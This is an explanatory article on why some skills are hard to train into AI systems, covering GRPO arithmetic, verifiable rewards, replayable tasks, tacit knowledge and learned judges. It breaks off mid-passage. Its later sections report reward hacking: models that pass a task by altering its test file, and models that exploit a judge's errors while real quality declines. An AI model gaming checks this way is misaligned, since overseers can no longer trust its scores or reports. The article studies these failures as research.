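# Which skills can AI systems not easily be trained on, and does a general model need them?

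## How AI systems acquire skills and what a training signal is

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding assistants acquire their skills through training, in which a program adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs improve. To make these adjustments, the program needs a training signal, meaning information about which outputs were better. Some kinds of work supply a lot of this information, while others seem to supply very little. This difference raises the questions of which skills developers cannot easily train an AI system on, and whether a general model, meaning one meant for any cognitive task, needs those skills.

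When a model tries to fix a failing program, a test can show within seconds whether the repaired code works, and the model can start again from the broken version thousands of times if needed. By contrast, a candidate for office gets a result only once every few years, and nobody can rerun the campaign with a different slogan. The written records of the two tasks also differ. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, an essay on the limits of automated AI research, Reed (2026) points out that coding is done in text, so a collection of programs contains the work itself, while a political biography only describes a politician's work. Reed doubts that even perfect prediction of such a biography would turn a model into a president.

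### What training changes

Most of the systems discussed here are large language models. Such a model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats, until it has produced a sentence, a proof or a program. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, has roughly a trillion weights and was trained on about ten trillion tokens of text.

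After training, a model's weights do not change in ordinary use. Whatever a user types goes into the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, have windows of up to a million tokens. If someone pastes in a manual, a model can make good use of it, which researchers call in-context learning, but the benefit ends with the session.

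### Four sources of skill

Nearly everything a model can do starts with predicting text. Developers gather a huge collection of writing and code, and at every token the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that follows. *bits per sample*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, uses the example "The sky is". An untrained model might give "blue" a probability of 0.001%, and the program then adjusts the weights to make "blue" more likely. Nobody needs to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. Knowing grammar, facts and the habits of programmers helps a model predict the next token, so a model that predicts well has learned a good deal of each.

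Developers then train the model on demonstrations, which are examples of a task done well, and it learns to imitate them token by token. This is usually called supervised fine-tuning, and it uses the same calculation as text prediction, on different text. Demonstrations need not come from people. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 samples for its R1 model, partly by generating answers with an earlier version of the model and keeping the best ones.

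People can sometimes tell a better answer from a worse one even when nobody can write down the ideal answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses that ability. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts, without seeing a correct answer. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps. People state their preferences among a model's outputs, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to reproduce those preferences, and the first model then practises against the reward model's scores. A reward model is one kind of learned judge.

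In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program or answer key scores the model's output without a human judge. For mathematics, the check may compare the final answer with a known one. For code, it may run unit tests, which are small programs that check whether software does what it should. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, built 400 practice environments on this principle, some of which rely on checking being far easier than solving. To set an integration problem, the environment differentiates a function and shows the model only the derivative, so the answer is already known. To check a Sudoku, it tests the rows, columns and boxes. According to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the language model Mellum 2 preferred RLVR to human feedback because every one of their training prompts could be checked automatically. They therefore didn't need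 a reward model, whose errors might have obscured the training signal.

Current models usually go through several of these stages. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, each on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to match the specialists' output probabilities. The sequence can vary. For R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, DeepSeek skipped demonstrations and went straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards.

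### One RLVR update, worked through

The workhorse of RLVR is a procedure called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, credit to their co-author Junxiao Song. The model answers the same problem several times, say eight. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ. The automatic check gives each attempt a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, and the training program works out how each attempt did relative to the rest of its group:

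advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of the eight attempts pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Two attempts lie 0.75 above the mean and six lie 0.25 below it, so the standard deviation is √((2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8) = √0.1875, or about 0.433. Each passing attempt therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failing attempt gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) has a shortcut that gives the same numbers. If a share p of the group passes, each passing attempt gets √((1 − p)/p) and each failing attempt gets −√(p/(1 − p)).

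Next, the program computes how the weights would have to change to make each attempt more probable. It multiplies each change by the attempt's advantage, averages the eight results and moves the weights a little in the direction of that average. This makes the two answers that passed more likely and the six that failed less likely. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if a correct answer came after some pointless steps, the update makes those steps more likely too.

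With pass/fail rewards the standard deviation has a second meaning. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the update equals the standard deviation multiplied by the difference between two averages: the average direction of the passing attempts and that of the failing ones. A group that splits evenly therefore gets the largest multiplier. For groups of eight the arithmetic comes out like this:

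| Passes out of 8 | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none passed | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none failed |

When all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean. The top of the fraction is then zero for every attempt, the weights do not move, and the group has taught the model nothing. (Strictly the formula asks for zero divided by zero, and programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid that.)

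This happens often. Bay and Yearick used another team's records of how often a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, solved each of 215,608 mathematics problems in 64 tries. They calculate that, for a model at that level, 44% of the problems would yield no update with groups of eight. For about 11%, no group size would help, since the model had solved them either every time or never. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, examined an actual training run with groups of four and found that 69% of the 800 logged groups were unanimous, mostly failures.

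The standard method wastes unanimous groups because it scores each attempt against the others in its group. Nie and colleagues also tried giving every pass +1 and every fail −1 regardless of the other attempts, so that even a unanimous group changed the model's weights. With groups of four, accuracy on GSM8K, a test of primary-school word problems, was 73.8%, against 28.4% for the standard method. With groups of eight, the gap was smaller, at 85.8% against 81.7%. The lack of signal from unanimous groups is therefore a limit of the standard method that can be worked around, though a group of eight failures still contains no right answer to move towards.

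### How little a pass or a fail can tell

Even a mixed group carries little information. The unit here is the bit, the amount one learns from a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model passes a problem with probability p, a single result carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

A pass-or-fail result provides the most information, 1 bit on average, when the success rate is 50%. The average falls to 0.47 bits at 10% and about 0.08 bits at 1%, because a failure that was nearly certain adds little information. The model may have written tens of thousands of tokens to get this one result.

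Text prediction provides much more information by comparison. The model sees the right answer at every token, and that answer carries −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it, so a less expected answer provides more to learn from. If the model gave "blue" a probability of 0.001% and "blue" is correct, the answer carries over 16 bits. Ord estimates a maximum of 16 bits per token early in this kind of training and about 3 for most of the rest. *Bits per sample* notes that to learn the same word by trial and error, a model would have to guess "halcyon", be told it was wrong, guess "serendipity", and continue through a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens.

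By this calculation, reinforcement learning should hardly work for language models, yet it works well, sometimes with visible gains after ten updates. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers an explanation that it labels speculative. It suggests that most of the bits in text prediction concern incidental matters, such as which of two synonyms a writer happened to choose, while the single bit at the end of an attempt concerns only success at the task. As support, the essay says that a model improves less by imitating its own successful attempts, which provides a signal at every token, than it does under reinforcement learning. It gives no measurements for this, and the explanation remains a hypothesis. The essay does accept that so few bits can move a model only a short way, so text prediction has to bring it close to success first.

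In a small experiment reported in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tried to teach several models to produce one exact film quotation, rewarding only the complete line. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for some 40 updates and then learned it. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. The researchers also tested a graded reward, based on how many edits separated an output from the target. They conclude that if this kind of feedback is dense and correct enough, a model can learn behaviour that it practically never showed before. The obstacle was therefore the all-or-nothing reward more than reinforcement learning itself.

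### Sample efficiency and transfer

Sample efficiency measures how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* estimates that a skilled person needs perhaps tens of hours to learn an unfamiliar video game. Older reinforcement learning systems, which began with random weights, needed far more play even for simple Atari games, partly because a person can already see and act sensibly before starting a game. Language models get a similar head start from learning to predict text, so the same trial-and-error methods need far fewer attempts with them.

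Transfer is improvement on tasks that a model was not trained on. Zeng and colleagues measured it by setting aside 50 of their 400 environments and training models on varying numbers of the rest. Models trained on more environments did better on the 50 they had not seen. All the environments were puzzles with automatic checks, so the result is evidence of transfer only between similar tasks. Transfer can also work in only one direction. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model only to solve mathematics problems, and its accuracy at judging whether a solution was correct rose only from 45.6% to 46.0%. Training it only to judge its own solutions raised that accuracy to 62.3%, and it then solved problems slightly better than the model trained to solve them.

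### Mathematics and coding in 2026

RLVR has had the most training material in mathematics and programming, and Chen and colleagues credit it with substantial progress in both. Before RLVR, the nine-billion-weight model that Nie and colleagues used got 25.5% of the GSM8K test problems right. After 200 updates with groups of eight, it got 81.7% under the standard formula. Both the model and the problems are small by the standards of 2026, so these figures are better evidence of the method's speed than of its limits. Not all of the gain was new ability. In a separate analysis of the plus-or-minus-one variant, the chance of success on a single try rose by 11.9 percentage points, but the chance of at least one success in a hundred tries rose by only 2.2. The training had mostly made the model more likely to find answers it could already produce.

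In coding, *bits per sample* rates current models as world-class at programming competitions but says they leave foreseeable bugs throughout a codebase. Similarly, Reed reports that on SWE-bench, a test made from real faults in open-source software, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

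## Why some skills are said to lack a training signal

An automatic grader can check whether a repaired program passes its tests. The maintainers apply further standards that nobody has turned into a test, and they would reject almost half of the repairs that graders accept. Long before language models existed, philosophers and economists asked whether machines could take over this kind of work, which people know how to do but can't fully explain.

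### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but few can explain how they do it. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why it stays unspoken. People could state relational tacit knowledge but haven't, because they keep secrets or don't realise what a newcomer needs to hear. In the 1970s Collins had studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser, and none succeeded from written sources alone. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as a cyclist's ability to balance without knowing the physics, although an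 engineer can write down the equations and build a machine that balances. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people learn it by living there. A cyclist riding through traffic, for example, has to know what drivers and pedestrians in that city expect of one another. Collins thought that only the collective kind was a lasting barrier to machines, because he saw no way to bring a machine up inside a society.

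In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor used Polanyi's idea to explain which jobs computers had changed. He argued that computers took over routine work such as bookkeeping because programmers could spell out every step, while cleaning, cooking and managing people stayed with humans. Autor thought machine learning might remove the need to spell out the steps by inferring the rules from examples, but he found its results at the time uneven.

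Those results have improved a great deal since, because learning from examples does not require anyone to state a rule. In a text that Willison (2025) reproduces, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, explains that developers specify an objective, such as accuracy at sorting pictures, and an automatic search then looks for a neural network that does well on it. *The verifiability gradient* quotes him as saying that older software easily automates what people can specify, while the newer kind easily automates what they can verify.

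Psychologists had seen something similar decades earlier using only a weighted sum. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a 1970 study by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians judged from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg worked out the weights on 11 test scales that best reproduced the clinician's verdicts, without needing the clinician to explain their reasoning. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the weights more consistently than a person does.

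The claim that machines cannot do what people cannot explain is no longer plausible, at least where people have left plenty of examples. It is still plausible for work that leaves few examples, or where nobody can tell good examples from bad ones.

### The argument in five premises

The modern argument is about practice more than words. It draws mainly on essays by three writers, none of whom sets it out in quite this form:

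1. To train a model by trial and error, developers must be able to check its attempts quickly, cheaply and accurately.
2. They must also be able to run the same task many times from the same starting point.
3. Many valuable skills, such as running a company or winning an election, do not allow this kind of practice.
4. Written material does not make up for the missing practice, because most of it describes the work instead of containing it.
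5. Practice at other tasks does not carry over far enough to make up for it either.

If all five premises hold, developers cannot use present methods to train models to do such work well. The premises do not rule out a different way of learning.

### Checking an attempt

Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gave the premise about checking its best-known form. Wei, an AI researcher, starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. His "verifier's law" then makes the ease of training an AI system on a task proportional to the ease of checking the results. He lists five conditions:

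1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. The check can rank solutions from better to worse, instead of only passing or failing them.

Finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side one meets all five criteria. Google has used AlphaEvolve, a system that improves solutions by guessing and checking, to work on this problem. A new diet fails the speed criterion. It takes a moment to propose that people eat only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet was good for them.

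Wei points out that researchers can move a task up this scale by preparing an answer key or a set of tests in advance. According to the essay *Rethinking Verifiability*, checking a competition answer without a key is almost as hard as finding it. The essay also notes that a task with only a weak overall check may have parts with strong checks, so a model could practise on those parts.

Wei gives no measurements for the law, so "proportional" is a figure of speech. His main support is that most of the tests researchers have proposed for AI are easy to check, and that AI systems have so far solved them. But he also says that a test without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the record contains very few tasks that are hard to check. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, an essay from around early 2025, similarly complains that its author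 knew of no benchmark that called for judgement, insightful writing or continuous learning. The record is good evidence that models come to master what developers can check, but much weaker evidence that they fail at everything else. Reward models trained on human preferences also already give developers a partial substitute for an automatic check.

### Repeating an attempt

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, noticed that computer use seemed to break Wei's law. It is easy to check whether an AI system has ordered an item online, yet models improved at using computers much more slowly than at coding. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel proposes that a task must also be "grindable", or replayable, meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it from the same starting point. A thousand copies can practise coding by each adding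 a missing feature to an identical piece of software, but if they tried to practise on Amazon's checkout page, Amazon would detect the bots and block them.

Karpathy had already expressed part of this idea in November 2025. In the text, which Willison reproduces, he says that a model can practise a task if the environment is resettable, efficient and rewardable, meaning that the model can start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic score. Patel adds the distinction between repetition and checking, and argues that a lack of repetition can hold a skill back by itself. He does not claim that it is the only cause. Models are also trained on less high-quality image and video data than text, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens.

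Developers can get round the block by building copies of the websites, but Patel calls this slow and labour-intensive. He expects computer use to improve greatly once AI systems can write the copies themselves. Some copies already existed, such as the replicas of Amazon, DoorDash and other sites used in REAL, a set of 112 tasks described in HackerNoon's *Can Your AI Actually Use a Computer?* REAL scores both the information an agent finds and the actions it takes.

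*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, allows a harder test of Patel's explanation. It has 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim from a pile of receipts, emails and bank records, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The developers built 31 websites for the benchmark to avoid bot blocks and changing page layouts. They score each task by checking the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints. An agent completes a task in full only if it passes every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes, according to Epoch AI, a research institute.

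Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result when the benchmark came out in June 2026. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped with the benchmark, lists later results on its *OSWorld 2.0* page, and so does a tracker run by Steel. OpenAI reports its own figure in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement.

| Model | Tasks completed in full | Partial score | Where the result comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's developers |
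| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | A run by Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | A second entry on Snorkel AI's list, with no reason given for the difference |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, on the tasks that run offline |

These rows are not strictly comparable, because Steel warns that the tasks and grading changed between releases, and companies ran some of the tests on their own models. Even so, Opus 5 completed about 50% more tasks than its predecessor on the lower of its two results, and more than twice as many on the higher. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports an Anthropic figure of 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on a newer version, OSWorld 2.1, but does not specify whether this is a full or a partial score. Ellis's *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon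 Tasks* (2026) reports that significant gaps between agents and people remained on long tasks in OS-Omni, a rival benchmark published in November 2026.

The speed of the improvement fits Patel's forecast, and his description of computer use as a laggard is quickly becoming outdated. But the improvement doesn't establish his explanation, because we can't tell from a test score what a model was trained on. Judging by the errors XLANG Lab found, the length of the work was probably as much of an obstacle as the shortage of copies. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes. On the long tasks, agents handled menus and buttons well enough, but they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check. They spent under 7% of their budget on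 finding and fixing their own errors.

The benchmark also shows roughly how much work it takes to build a replayable task. Two people completed each task to confirm it was solvable, and several AI agents then attempted it to expose gaps in the scoring. For instance, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the scoring checks only the places along the way, an agent can get credit for a driving route. Developers can do this much work for an expenses system, but to make a company or an election replayable, they would have to replicate the customers or the voters.

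### The arithmetic of practice

Suppose a coding task takes ten minutes and a developer runs 1,000 copies of a model on it around the clock. Each copy makes 144 attempts a day, so together they make 144,000. A business plan that takes a year to test gives one result per firm per year. The developer would have to run 144,000 real firms for a year to get as many results as one day of coding practice provides.

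The firms would also differ from one another. When 1,000 copies start from the same broken program, any difference in the results comes from what the copies did. Two firms have different customers, competitors and luck. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a better pricing policy raises a firm's chance of a profitable first year from 50% to 55%. The standard formula for the number of firms needed under each policy is

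n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560.

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The developer would therefore need about 3,120 firms, each trading for a year, to learn one fact about pricing. The coding model makes that many attempts in under forty minutes.

One result a year is the worst case, because firms produce other information during the year. Managers learn from daily sales figures and even more frequent complaints, and a model might too. But these early figures are only proxies for the annual result, because a price cut can improve this month's sales and ruin the year's. Patel adds that nobody can go back and change a single decision to find out which one made the difference. The premise that such work does not allow practice is therefore sound for the final result, but weaker for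 the many small judgements that lead up to it.

### Text about a task and a record of it

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about business and politics, but Reed argues that most of it is the wrong kind of text. He compares training a language model on most jobs to training AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess by playing against itself, on chess commentary instead of games. Commentary explains why a move was clever, while a game record contains the moves and the result. His own example is the card game Dominion. Claude can write convincing advice about it but, according to Reed, cannot win, though he gives no test results for this.

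To show how much the difference matters, Reed asks how good AI systems would now be at coding if the internet had never existed. He guesses that progress would have been painful and taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks AI companies are in that position now for most other tasks, because nobody keeps a public archive of negotiations or fundraising rounds as programmers do of their code on the website GitHub.

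*OSWorld 2.0* reports the same shortage. It found that people rarely publish complete professional workflows, because these involve sensitive data, in-house software or the conventions of one field, and that they tend to publish introductory tutorials instead. Its annotators watched tutorials, read the documentation, tried out the software and then built about 90% of the tasks. This complicates Reed's point, because descriptions were evidently useful to people who could also practise a little.

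Many professions also combine work that is recorded with work that is only described. A lawyer's contracts and court filings are the work itself, while the talks that led to a settlement usually leave no transcript. Reed calls his claim that AI companies lack the data they need "partly a guess". His more radical claim is that some of the data does not exist yet. Nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until someone offers it to them, and even a very intelligent simulator could not supply their answer in advance. He concludes that automated AI research inside a data centre would not be enough to produce these skills.

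### Whether practice carries over

According to Patel, AI developers are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks will produce a general ability to make plans, recover from mistakes and learn quickly within a session. If a model could learn to run a company by solving enough coding and office tasks, it would not matter that companies themselves allow so little practice. Patel doubts that the bet will work but calls it an open question. He sees a hint in a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who told him that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when it has to work with long ones. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, which is about the length of the material and not about new kinds of skill.

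Evidence on transfer from November 2026 is mixed. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, against 27.6% for Fable 5.1, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it improved even on robot tasks it had never explicitly practised. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Neither result isolates transfer, because an outsider cannot tell how closely the robot tasks resembled something in Fable's training, and a model may fall short at Epoch for other reasons, such as lacking information about how Epoch wants things done.

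This premise is the least settled of the five, and the conclusion depends on it most. The other four could all be true, and a model might still become a competent manager if practice at checkable work carried over widely enough to other kinds of work.

### People learn these skills too

An obvious objection to this argument is that people learn to run companies and hospital wards, mostly without thousands of attempts, so they must get some training signal.

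The reply is only as good as the expertise it relies on, which Kahneman and Klein offer a way to judge. Kahneman spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition and Klein its successes, and they were surprised to find that they largely agreed. They consider an expert's confidence weak evidence that an intuition is sound, and would trust the intuition only if two conditions hold. The situation must contain regular cues to what is going on or about to happen, and the expert must have had enough opportunity to learn them, with good feedback.

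Fire commanders meet both conditions. A burning building usually shows some sign before it collapses, and an experienced commander has seen many fires. In Klein's research, commanders rarely compared options. They thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out, and used it if they saw no problem. Long-range political forecasters meet neither condition. Philip Tetlock found that the experts he studied forecast political events no better than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-range political forecasting is impossible. They also cite a review by Shanteau, who found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts.

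Experience can even teach the wrong lesson. An early twentieth-century physician had hunches about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid, and he checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue. Because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease, which seemed to confirm his hunches.

The reply therefore works for nurses and fire commanders, whose skill is evidence that a signal exists, but not for stock-picking, where the experts may have no skill for a machine to match. It is less clear whether it works for company founders. Kahneman and Klein note that many of the strategic hunches celebrated in business books owe more to luck than to genius, so a famous founder's record does not prove that there was a skill to learn.

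Real skills differ in how much practice they allow. Chess masters need an estimated 10,000 hours, which 1,000 copies of a model would complete in ten hours, but a founder may start only three companies in a lifetime. If founders do improve, they must be learning from something more frequent than a company's success or failure, such as customers' reactions, colleagues' advice and other firms' mistakes. Kahneman and Klein say that fire commanders probably also learned from fires they had only imagined or talked about. A model could have access to much of this information, but nobody has shown how to use it to update the model's weights reliably from so few cases.

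### Three claims in one

When people say that a skill has no training signal, they may mean that no signal exists, that the signal is too sparse for current methods, or that nobody has collected it. These claims require different evidence and different remedies.

If no signal exists, better learning methods and more data will not help. Political forecasting decades ahead probably has no signal, but people can't do it either, so a model that fails at it isn't missing a skill that humans have. Reed's example of the new product is a milder case, because a signal appears as soon as the product goes on sale.

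A more efficient learner could still use a signal that is too sparse for current models. Patel thinks most of the missing skills have such a signal. He says that models in training are about a millionth as sample-efficient as people, though he offers no measurement for that figure. Better learning methods would help, and so would a realistic simulator. Reed objects that even a huge gain in efficiency doesn't help when there is no relevant data. Both could be right, because a year of trading produces a little data and an unlaunched product produces none.

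If nobody has collected the signal, the remedy is to record it. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then built a course that taught the cues to new nurses. Patel proposes that AI systems learn from the work they already do for users.

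A single skill can have more than one of these problems. The table lists the main gap in each of six kinds of work.

| Kind of work | What it mainly lacks | Which claim fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and conversation | An answer that everyone accepts as right | No single signal exists where good readers disagree |
| Forecasting world events | A prompt result | Too sparse for events months or years away, and perhaps no signal for the distant future |
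| Research judgement | A direct measure of scientific value | Too sparse, since the value of research shows late and proxies such as citations stand in for it |
| Running a business for months | Repeated attempts from the same starting point | Too sparse, with one final result per firm |
| Skilled manual work | Recordings of touch, force and movement | Mostly uncollected |
| Knowledge held inside one workplace | A record that outsiders can use | Mostly uncollected, and sparse because each workplace differs |

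## Writing and conversation, where no answer is simply right

Two good readers can disagree about a short story without either being wrong, so developers have no answer key for training a model to write one. The same is true of much everyday conversation, such as advice on dealing with a difficult colleague. Trained readers still agree more often than chance would predict. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked people which of two literary passages was better written, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In one round, readers from graduate creative writing programmes reached 0.41, and college-educated general readers only 0.08. A model could therefore learn something from the trained readers' judgements, but one general reader's judgement does little to predict another's.

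Developers can train a model on such work by using a learned judge in place of the missing automatic check, or they can train it on checkable tasks such as mathematics and hope that the gains transfer.

### Building a judge

Many reward models learn from pairs of answers. *UniCreative* (2026) argues that choosing between two pieces of writing suits human intuition better than scoring each one alone, and that it reduces the variation caused by some prompts being harder than others. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

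P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the judge until these probabilities fit the choices people made. *StoryAlign* (2026) describes a collection of 43,827 such choices for creative writing, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a judge trained on clinical psychologists' preferences among counselling replies. Other records of approval, such as citations to scientific papers, can also be used for training.

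A single score doesn't show which qualities earned it. Rubrics address this by splitting quality into written criteria, each with a weight, which a language model then marks as met or not met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual reward, which is the weight of the criteria an answer meets divided by the total weight. (For a criterion that describes a fault, the answer earns the weight by avoiding it.)

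*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for an answer consisting of three bullet points, referring to Paris and avoiding the word "travel". An answer that meets two of the three conditions gets 2/3 instead of zero, so training can distinguish it from one that meets none. Averaging the verdicts also reduces noise. A single yes-or-no verdict can have a variance of up to 1/4, while the average of K verdicts has a variance of at most 1/(4K) if their errors are independent. The drawback is that incomplete answers earn some reward.

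To test the method, Dash and colleagues chose instructions that a program can check, but used the program only to measure the result. One model wrote a checklist for each prompt and another judged the answers. After 500 updates, a seven-billion-weight model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 73.9% to 85.0%. Training with the program itself raised it to 88.9%, so training with the judge achieved about three-quarters of that gain. This is good evidence that a judge can replace a missing check, although obeying a word limit is much simpler than writing well.

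### Imitating people with VARL

Another kind of judge learns from human writing itself, without anyone stating preferences or criteria. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine such a judge with an ordinary check in a method called VARL, short for Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning. It works as follows:

1. Researchers collect prompts together with answers that people wrote. For stories, they used 25,000 well-rated examples from a Reddit writing forum.
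2. The model they are training, called the generator, writes its own answers to the prompts.
3. A check gives each answer 1 or 0. For a bug fix, the check runs unit tests. For a story, another language model compares it with a human story and picks the better one.
4. A second model, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a person wrote the answer. It learns this from a mixture of human and generated answers.
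5. The reward is the check's result multiplied by the discriminator's probability. A bug fix that passes its tests and looks 70% likely to be human earns 0.7, and one that fails its tests earns nothing, however human it looks.
6. The generator's weights change by GRPO, the procedure used in RLVR. The discriminator keeps training alongside it, and so learns to spot any new habit the generator picks up.

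The discriminator discourages the generator from repeating itself. If a feature appears in a share h of human stories and a share m of generated ones, an ideal discriminator given only that feature would estimate the probability of a human author as h / (h + m). When Damani and colleagues trained without a discriminator, over half of the generated stories were ominous, compared with about 10% of human ones. An ominous story would then score about 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, while a story with a feature equally common in both would score 0.5. The generator could raise its score by writing fewer ominous stories until the shares matched.

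In bug fixing, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%. Training on the tests alone did as well, but that model often rewrote the whole program, while the VARL model made small repairs as people do. Another task had a deliberate loophole that let the model pass by altering the test file instead of solving an arithmetic puzzle. Models trained on the check alone cheated in over 96% of cases, even after first learning from demonstrations. Models trained with VARL cheated in 1% of cases, and their true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

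The results for stories were more modest. The model's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, as scored by the language model GPT-5.5 rather than human readers. The check for stories was itself a learned judge, and training on it alone gave a slightly higher win rate but much less varied stories. Training on the discriminator alone barely raised the win rate, so most of the gain in quality depended on the check, while the discriminator added variety and a human manner.

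When the researchers gave the discriminator whole stories, it relied on their length, and training became unstable. They therefore gave it summaries of plot, style and tone instead, which meant deciding in advance which features of a story mattered.

### When a model learns to please its judge

Every learned judge is a proxy for what people want, and a model trained against it for long enough tends to exploit its errors. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes an earlier finding that, as a model trains against a reward model, real quality rises, peaks and then declines. The judge's score keeps rising, so it doesn't reveal the decline.

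Mahmoud and colleagues measured this on medical and science questions. They trained copies of a seven-billion-weight model with either a weaker judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models from different companies then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 updates, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel models rejected.

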